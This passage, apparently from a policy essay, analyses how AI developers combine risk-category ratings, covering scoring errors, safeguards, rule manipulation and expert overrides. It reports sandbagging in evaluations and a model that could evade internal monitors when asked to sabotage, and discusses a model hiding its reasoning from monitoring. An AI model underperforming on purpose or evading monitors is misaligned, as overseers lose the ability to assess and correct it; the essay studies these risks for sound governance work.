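The two-part clause and the count of two Mediums miss R equally often, but the clause raises about half as many false alarms on a model with one Medium, because a mistake in CBRN or persuasion can't complete the pair it requires. The count does better than the clause on Q. It catches Q even if two of the four levels are too low, so it misses Q only 0.4% of the time.

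Averages are less sensitive to scoring errors than any of these rules. If four numerical scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in their average is half as large. But low scores can still offset a dangerous one, even if every score is accurate.

Real error rates also depend on how close a model is to a threshold. GPT-4o's persuasion score was borderline, so another round of tests could easily have changed its rating. Its Low rating in cybersecurity was much less likely to change, since it had solved almost none of the harder hacking challenges.

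### When the errors have a common cause

Testers who use weak prompts or poor tools will probably underrate a model in every category. A model may also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The next table compares independent mistakes with the opposite extreme, where any mistake made in one category is made in all of them.

| Outcome | Independent mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
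|---|---|---|
| Highest-category rule gives Q a false High | 18.5% | 5% |
| Two-part clause misses R | 19% | 10% |
| Highest-category rule misses a model that is High in two categories | 1% | 10% |
| Count of two Mediums misses Q | 0.4% | 10% |

Sharing improves the first two figures because the mistakes happen together. It makes the last two much worse because a correct score in one category can no longer make up for a miss in another. Even if only half of the 10% comes from a common cause, the highest-category rule misses the model with two Highs about 5% of the time, roughly five times the rate when errors are independent.

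*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The teams that test an AI model's risk categories may have even more in common, including their tools and prompting methods. Repeating a test in the same way won't reveal a shared mistake, so a second assessment is most useful if it uses a different method.

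Sandbagging is harder to correct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. The tests pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result isn't evidence that Astra hid abilities by its own choice, but it does make a clean monitoring record less reassuring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

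Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI should respond to sandbagging by finding a way to overcome it or by using "a conservative upper bound" based on results without sandbagging. When rating categories in combination, the developer should apply such a bound to every category in which the model might have recognised that it was being tested. If the developer corrects only the category where it detected sandbagging, the other category in a dangerous pair may still be rated Low.

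### Rating up when a level can't be ruled out

A cautious developer can treat a model as having reached a level until the evidence rules that out. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes having done this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. It also notes that some tests can rule a capability out but can't establish it. For example, a model that fails simple hacking exercises is unlikely to manage a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, but passing the exercises doesn't show that it could.

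Astra is the clearest example of such a rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. It tightened isolation and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*.

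OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

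Rating up gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its controls 25 days before the designation, and the later evidence supported the decision. But one case can't show how often such warnings are right. A developer should also decide beforehand which duties start when it can't rule a level out and which wait until it has confirmed the level. In August, OpenAI stopped only some of the work on Astra, which was less than the halt that the 2025 framework calls for at Critical.

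### When both parts of a combination are uncertain

OpenAI's decision about Astra concerned a single category. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it had assigned the higher risk level for cybersecurity but not for autonomy. A clause that covers both categories needs to specify what happens when neither level is certain.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is really Medium in cybersecurity and a 30% chance that it is really Medium in autonomy. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 9%. If one underlying ability determines both, the chance is 30%. It could even be zero, if the model has one or the other but never both. For any two chances p and q, the chance of having both lies between these limits:

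the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 ≤ chance of both ≤ the smaller of p and q

A developer that rounds each level up to Medium before applying the clause will treat a combination with a 9% to 30% chance as certain. But multiplying the two chances may understate the danger, because AI capabilities tend to improve together.

A better question is whether the developer can rule out the combination itself. This is often easier than settling both levels, since ruling out either part is enough. If thorough tests show that the model always loses track of a long operation, it can't carry out the intrusion alone, however good it is at hacking. The autonomy tests must then be especially strong, because the whole decision depends on them. If the developer can't rule out either part, it should test them together and limit access to the model in the meantime.

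When scores are uncertain, a developer can also give each category a range of levels. It then applies the rule twice, once with every category at its lowest level and once with every category at its highest. If raising a category's level never lowers the overall rating, the two results are the lowest and highest possible overall ratings.

For example, suppose a model is rated Low to Medium in cybersecurity and autonomy, and Low in the other two categories. The highest-category rule gives an overall range of Low to Medium, but adding the clause for the pair widens this to Low to High. The wider range is more informative because the developer can see from it that one further test could change the release decision.

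### Combining levels before or after safeguards

OpenAI's 2023 release gate used post-mitigation levels. If a developer lowers each category's level to account for safeguards before combining the levels, the overall rating can fail to reflect a dangerous combination. That is reasonable while the safeguards work, but the developer also needs to know what happens when they fail.

In the hypothetical scorecard in OpenAI's 2023 framework, persuasion and autonomy are Medium before mitigation and Low afterwards, while cybersecurity and CBRN are Low throughout. A developer using this scorecard might rate a model High if it is at least Medium in both persuasion and autonomy, because such a model might run a fraud campaign by itself.

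| What has failed | Persuasion | Autonomy | Highest-category rule | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A safeguard that covers only persuasion | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| A safeguard that covers only autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| One refusal and monitoring layer that covers all four categories | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

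If the shared layer fails, every category returns to its pre-mitigation level at once, restoring the original combination of risks. The post-mitigation profile doesn't show this risk because it is four Lows whether the safeguards are shared or separate.

Sharing a safeguard across categories can make them much more likely to lose protection together. Suppose each safeguard has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. Two separate safeguards that fail independently will both fail in 0.25% of years, while one shared safeguard will fail in 5%. If safeguards have lowered a model's risk from Medium to Low in four categories, the chance that all four return to Medium in a given year is 1 in 160,000 with separate safeguards and 1 in 20 with a shared one.

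Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different occasions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a test of checks on AI agents' actions in which two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Both judges missed the same 5.2% of those actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent.

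OpenAI's safeguards for Astra show why it matters whether safeguards fail on the same requests. The company combines trained refusals with classifiers (automatic filters) and later detection of misuse. OpenAI reports that in tests that tried to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the classifiers missed a tenth of the remaining 8.5%, 0.85% of all the requests would get past both layers. But if the wording that gets past the model's refusals also gets past the classifiers, the figure could be as high as 8.5%.

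Monitoring of the model's written reasoning could be a shared weakness too. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools this way, but found that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. A model that hid its reasoning well could weaken this safeguard in every category. It could also hide deliberate underperformance in tests, so its pre-mitigation risk levels might be set too low when its safeguards were weakest.

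Theft of the model also removes every safeguard at once, so for decisions about security the developer should combine the pre-mitigation levels.

Shared safeguards can still be useful. One well-tested layer may be more reliable than four weak ones, and OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. The developer can keep the shared layer and add a protection that works differently, such as limiting the model's access to tools.

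### What an assessor can ask for

An assessor should ask for the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation profiles, with a combined rating for each. If only the pre-mitigation profile triggers a clause, the release depends on the safeguards that account for the difference.

The assessor should then identify which categories each safeguard covers and work out what the combined rating would be without each shared safeguard. This shouldn't take much extra work at OpenAI, whose Safeguards Reports already match each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it. The assessor can redo the rating without each safeguard that is listed against several routes.

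A High rating with the main safeguard removed shouldn't automatically block release. A model that is High before mitigation will often be High in this test too, so an automatic block would make it almost impossible to release any model that relies on safeguards. The rating is more useful as a reason to require a second safeguard of a different kind, or to check how quickly the developer could withdraw access.

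Finally, the assessor should ask for ranges instead of single levels, and for the evidence behind each end. The assessor can work out what to test next from "Low to Medium, because the longest test lasted two hours", but not from "Low" alone.

### Whether caution makes every model High

The main objection to this is that several cautious steps in a row can make the rating useless. Suppose a developer can't rule out the next level up in any category, so it raises every level by one. A model with four Lows now has four Mediums, and the clause for cybersecurity and autonomy makes it High overall, although no test found even a Medium ability. Every other profile starts with at least one category at Medium or above, which ends up at High or Critical. All 256 profiles would therefore be rated High or Critical overall.

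A rating that never changes can't guide decisions, and staff will start treating exceptions as routine. Unnecessary safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

A risk rating conveys little once many models share it, as OpenAI's recent models show. GPT-6.1 Terra, like Astra, meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI made Terra available to all its Plus and Pro subscribers, among others. GPT-6 Cyber is also Critical, but OpenAI initially released it only to a small group of vetted customers, and CNA reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. These ratings aren't overly cautious, since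 they reflect what OpenAI believes the models can do. But a reader who knows only that both models are Critical can't tell why their access rules differ so much.

The objection is a good reason not to round up at every step. The developer should combine its best estimates first, then work out the cautious rating separately and publish both. A rating of "Medium, with High not ruled out" differs from "High", and the developer can say which test would settle the question and when it will run that test.

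The two ratings can then trigger different duties. The cautious rating should determine steps that are easy to undo, such as extra monitoring, because a mistake there does little harm. It should also determine whether to release the model for public download, since the developer can't undo that. For most other decisions, the best estimate is a more reasonable guide, provided the developer lowers it only in response to new evidence.

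## Testing a rule before relying on it

An assessor can find many of a rule's faults without testing another model, because four categories with four levels each give only 256 possible profiles to try it on. The early checks need only a spreadsheet, but the later ones need past scorecards and some knowledge of how the developer makes decisions.

### Raise one category at a time

A higher level in any category should never lower the overall rating. Otherwise, a developer could improve a model's rating by making the model more dangerous. To check for this, the assessor raises the categories in each profile by one level, one at a time, and compares the overall rating before and after each change. Larger rises are made up of single steps, so they don't need separate comparisons. The full table needs 768 comparisons, which a computer can do instantly.

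The highest-category rule passes, and so does any sum with positive weights. A conjunction clause passes if its condition is "at least Medium". But a rule that gives an overall High when exactly two categories are Medium fails. It rates Model R High and Model Q Medium, even though Q is Medium in the same two categories as R and in two others.

Deductions can cause the same fault. A developer worried about counting an ability twice might subtract points when cybersecurity and autonomy are both at least Medium. Suppose each Medium counts for 1, a total of 1 is enough for an overall Medium, and the deduction is 2. A model with Medium in cybersecurity alone scores 1 and is rated Medium overall. If it also reaches Medium in autonomy, it scores 0 and drops to Low. The deduction should never be larger than the points the second Medium adds.

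A developer might defend such a result by arguing that some abilities make a model safer. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that cyber capability also helps protect vulnerable systems. But that benefit depends on which defenders get the model and how quickly they fix the flaws in their systems. The developer should argue for the benefit openly when deciding on access, instead of building it into the rating.

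### List every profile and read the disagreements

Next, the assessor lists the rating each candidate rule gives to each of the 256 profiles. The combination rules below differ from the highest-category rule only on the 15 profiles whose highest level is Medium.

| Rule | Profiles raised to High | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Four Mediums count as High | 1 | Q |
| Clause for cybersecurity, autonomy and persuasion | 2 | Q, with CBRN at Medium or Low |
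| Clause for cybersecurity and autonomy | 4 | R, Q and the two profiles between them |
| Separate clauses for cybersecurity with autonomy and CBRN with persuasion | 7 | R, S and every profile with three or four Mediums |
| Two Mediums count as High | 11 | All except the four with a single Medium |

An average differs from the highest-category rule far more often. If the levels are coded 0 to 3 and the average is rounded to the nearest level (halves upwards), the overall rating is only Medium for 90 of the 240 profiles that have a High or Critical category. Forty of those 90 include a Critical. An assessor who sees these results needs little further testing to reject the average.

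A plain sum with the levels numbered 1 to 4 and a cut-off of 7 is less drastic. It differs from the highest-category gate on nine profiles. It lets through the four with one High and three Lows, and it blocks the five with at least three Mediums and nothing higher.

The two separate pair clauses and the counting rule disagree on only four profiles, each with two Mediums that neither clause names together. These are worth reading one by one:

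- Cybersecurity with persuasion has an obvious use. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Medium persuasion would make a model a significant aid to spear phishers, who send deceptive messages to chosen victims. An attacker who gets a password this way still needs technical skill to exploit it.
- CBRN with autonomy could help someone obtain materials. OpenAI tests whether a model can use tools to order the ingredients of a biological weapon online.
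- Persuasion with autonomy could let a model run a fraud campaign by itself.
- Cybersecurity with CBRN is harder to connect, though someone may be able to describe a route through a laboratory's computers.

If the developer considers every pair dangerous except cybersecurity with CBRN, it needs five clauses, which together raise 10 profiles. The counting rule raises 11 and takes one sentence to write.

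The number of profiles that a rule changes doesn't predict how often the rule will matter, because some profiles are much more likely than others. The five models that OpenAI rated had only four different profiles, none of which was among the four disputed profiles.

### Apply the rule to past models

The published scorecards let an assessor see what each rule would have done in practice.

| Rule | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
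|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest category | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Clause for cybersecurity and autonomy | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Separate clauses for the two pairs | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Two Mediums count as High | Medium | High | High | High | High |

The counting rule gives each of the five models the same rating as the two pair clauses do, so no one can use these scorecards to choose between the rule and the clauses.

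Under the counting rule, OpenAI's 2023 release gate would have blocked o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 until each had no more than one category at Medium. OpenAI would have had to bring one category down to Low for o1 and GPT-4.5, two for o3-mini and three for deep research. Under the clause for cybersecurity and autonomy instead, the gate would have blocked only deep research, and lowering either category to Low would have allowed its release. OpenAI could have continued developing all four models, since the development gate allowed High.

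The effect on security is less clear. OpenAI promised to harden its security if a model's pre-mitigation risk was High "in any of the considered categories", so an overall High produced by combining Mediums wouldn't have triggered that duty. A developer that adds a combination rule to an existing framework should state which gates use the overall rating.

GPT-4.5 is a difficult case for the counting rule. OpenAI rated it Medium in CBRN because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered this risk limited because these experts already have extensive knowledge. Most experts can also write as convincingly as a model rated Medium in persuasion. The combination therefore seems to add little to what they can already do, although a model can produce far more text. The organisation METR found that an earlier version of GPT-4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks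 of only around 30 minutes. Deep research is a stronger candidate for a High rating, which it would have received under all five combination rules in the first table.

No known catastrophe has followed from these four releases, but four are far too few to show whether the highest-category rule was right to allow them. Even if each model that the counting rule would have stopped had carried a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an enormous risk, there would still have been an 81% chance of seeing none (0.95⁴). Ruling out a risk of 1% per release with 95% confidence would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards for o1 and deep research, so the outcome doesn't depend on the ratings alone. The lack of a catastrophe isn't evidence for the stricter rules either.

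Past scorecards are better evidence of how often a rule would delay releases. A developer that wouldn't accept four delays in five releases should say so before adopting the counting rule, because it will probably abandon the rule the first time the rule blocks an important release.

### Change the list of categories

An overall rating shouldn't depend much on how a developer defines its risk categories. To test this, the assessor removes each category in turn and recalculates the ratings, then splits each category in two and recalculates them again.

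A real example is OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion in 2025. The table removes that category from the older scorecards and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Model | Highest category | Two Mediums count as High | Separate clauses for the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium → Low | Medium → Low | Medium → Low |
| o1 | Medium | High → Medium | High → Medium |
| o3-mini | Medium | High | High → Medium |
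| Deep research | Medium | High | High |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | High → Medium | High → Medium |

The highest-category rule changes one rating, the counting rule three and the pair clauses four, although the models are exactly the same.

OpenAI explained that it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead address persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of influence operations. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium in persuasion. That timing is weak evidence that the change was self-serving, since a Medium rating didn't block a release.

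However, these arguments mainly concern political influence. The 2023 category also included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Those abilities matter for a network intrusion even if the model can't sway an election. The 2025 framework mentions both in its research categories but doesn't give them levels. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework again lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but it doesn't define tiers either, so a clause that includes persuasion would have no level to use. When a developer drops a category, the assessor should find out what happened to each test in it.

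Splitting a category causes a different problem, because it can raise a model's overall rating even though the model has gained no new ability. In 2025, OpenAI divided model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers a model's ability to survive and spread by itself. Suppose Model Q is Medium in all three and its other categories are unchanged. Its highest level is still Medium, but with the codes 0, 1, 5 and 25, its total rises from 4 to 6, which passes the cut-off of 5 for High. The counting rule also raises a model that was Medium only in autonomy to High, because it now has three Mediums.

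Merging categories has the opposite effect. A developer could leave Model S with a single Medium by putting CBRN and persuasion into one "misuse" category.

Splitting a category doesn't affect the highest-category rule if the old category took the highest level of its parts, as many of OpenAI's did. A developer that uses a sum can limit the effect by capping the new parts' total at the old category's maximum contribution. If autonomy is split, a clause for cybersecurity and autonomy needs to specify which part of autonomy it means, because long-range autonomy matters more than self-improvement for an intrusion. Threat scenarios are affected least, because the steps of an attack stay the same whatever the developer calls its categories.

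OpenAI has acknowledged that it grouped risks into categories partly for operational efficiency. If category boundaries partly reflect how a company divides up its work, then a count of Medium ratings partly reflects that division too.

### Look for room to manipulate

A rule leaves room for manipulation wherever someone who already knows the test results can still change the rating. This matters even if everyone is honest, because people who have spent a year building a model may find the arguments for releasing it more convincing.

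Developers can make a risk level easier or harder to reach by changing its definition. Under OpenAI's 2023 definitions, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws in all software. The 2025 definition made Critical easier to reach by requiring this only for many well-defended critical systems. The change in biology partly went the other way. In 2023, a model that helped an expert develop any new kind of threat was rated High. In 2025, High covers only help for novices with known threats, and Critical covers highly dangerous new ones, so a model that helps an expert develop a weaker new threat no longer clearly fits either level.

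None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's change log describes either of these changes, which supports Mowshowitz's warning that the log is incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that without a proper log, outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from a reasonable update.

The timing of a change also matters. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI then designated Astra Critical under the existing definition, so there is no sign that it moved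 the threshold to avoid that rating. Still, the people writing the new version know which models are close to each threshold. OpenAI could address this by rating its current models under both versions and publishing the results.

A developer could also publish its reasons for each change. Under OpenAI's 2023 procedure, anyone proposing to change the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against, but the summary went only to the company's own decision-makers.

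Borderline scores deserve the most attention when a single level decides the outcome. The assessor can find these scores by lowering each category by one level in turn and recalculating the rating. With the clause for cybersecurity and autonomy, lowering either of those categories would have allowed the release of deep research. Under the counting rule, lowering any one category would not have allowed its release, but lowering one would have been enough to release o1 or GPT-4.5. The assessor should compare the deciding scores with the raw results. OpenAI published 95% confidence intervals for some of GPT-4.5's tests and warned that these can be too narrow when a test has few problems.

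Thresholds set in advance help less if the developer doesn't have to follow them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment this way is reasonable when a test turns out to be faulty, but the developer should record what the result would have been under the preset threshold.

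Setting weights and cut-offs after testing gives a developer even more room to fit the rule to the rating it wants. With the codes 0, 1, 5 and 25, a developer that had already seen deep research's results could raise the cut-off for High from 4 to 5 and present the change as a general principle, even though it would lower the rating only for models with the same category levels. Publishing the rule before testing starts prevents this.

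Finally, the assessor should check what happens after the rating, because a developer may be able to relax its safeguards without changing the model's rating. The 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework generally doesn't say how much assurance this takes. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together.

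### What a public report should contain

An outsider should be able to recalculate the overall rating from published information. For this, the report needs:

- the rule as it stood before testing began, with its date and every code, weight, cut-off and clause
- the level in each category before and after safeguards, including Low and Medium, with a range if the level is uncertain
- the test results behind each level, the scores that would have led to a different one, and the reasons for any departure from them
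- the tests in each category, and any that the developer has added, moved or dropped since its last report
- the rating under the previous version, if the rule has changed
- every override, with the people who made it, its direction and the evidence for it

GPT-4.5's system card meets part of this standard. It gives the post-mitigation level in all four categories, so anyone can apply any of the rules and check how OpenAI combined the levels. However, OpenAI reports how many hacking challenges the model solved and concludes that this falls short of Medium without giving the percentage that would have been enough, so a reader can't check how it chose the cybersecurity level.

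Outsiders would find it harder to apply a combination rule under the 2025 framework. With its major releases, OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations for each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise them. For research categories, including long-range autonomy, it promises only summaries where feasible. An outsider applying a clause that combines cybersecurity and autonomy might therefore have evidence only for cybersecurity. The framework also has no levels below High. By contrast, in April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", to its framework in certain domains.

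OpenAI no longer determines post-mitigation risk levels by repeating the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. Instead, it assesses how well each safeguard works. This is probably better evidence, since people find ways around refusals, but it doesn't produce a level that can be put into a formula. A developer that works this way should explain how its findings about safeguards change the overall rating.

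Some results have to stay secret because publishing them would help attackers. An outside auditor could confirm those results, and readers could still recalculate the rating from the category levels. In 2023, OpenAI said independent auditors would check its scorecards. In 2025, it promised outside evaluation only if it decided a release warranted deeper testing, and then only when "available and feasible".

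### Whether experts should be able to overrule the result

A rule uses only the information that the developer puts into it, but experts may also know, for example, that the answers to a test had leaked or that a model stopped working on tasks it could have finished. Experts therefore seem to need some power to depart from the rule. Whether this power improves the rating depends largely on whether they can raise it, lower it, or both.

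In this invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous. The rule alone stops 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. A panel then judges every model and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the rule was right. The table gives the average results.

| Power of the panel | Dangerous models stopped, out of 10 | Harmless models stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
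| May only raise a rating | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| May only lower a rating | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| May do either | 8 | 18 |

A panel that can move the rating in either direction replaces the rule. In this example it does worse than the rule, because it stops the same number of dangerous models and twice as many harmless ones. A more accurate panel would do better. But a panel that can only lower ratings, however accurate it is, can never catch a dangerous model that the rule has missed.

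Allowing overrides that raise a rating catches the most dangerous models, but it also blocks 25 harmless ones. Such an override should therefore usually lead to another test or limited access instead of an outright block.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can renew members' one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November document, the group may review decisions from research to public release, and a board committee oversees them.

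This structure makes someone clearly responsible, but it puts the people under the most commercial pressure in charge of exceptions. Other companies have similar weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent from the twelve safety frameworks they assessed, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

A better arrangement would let the panel raise a rating on its own. Lowering one should require new evidence, a published explanation, and the agreement of a reviewer whom the company's leadership didn't appoint. The developer should also keep a public count of overrides in each direction. If nearly all of them lower the rating, either the rule is too strict or the panel is under pressure. If the rule is too strict, the developer should change it openly rather than keep making exceptions.
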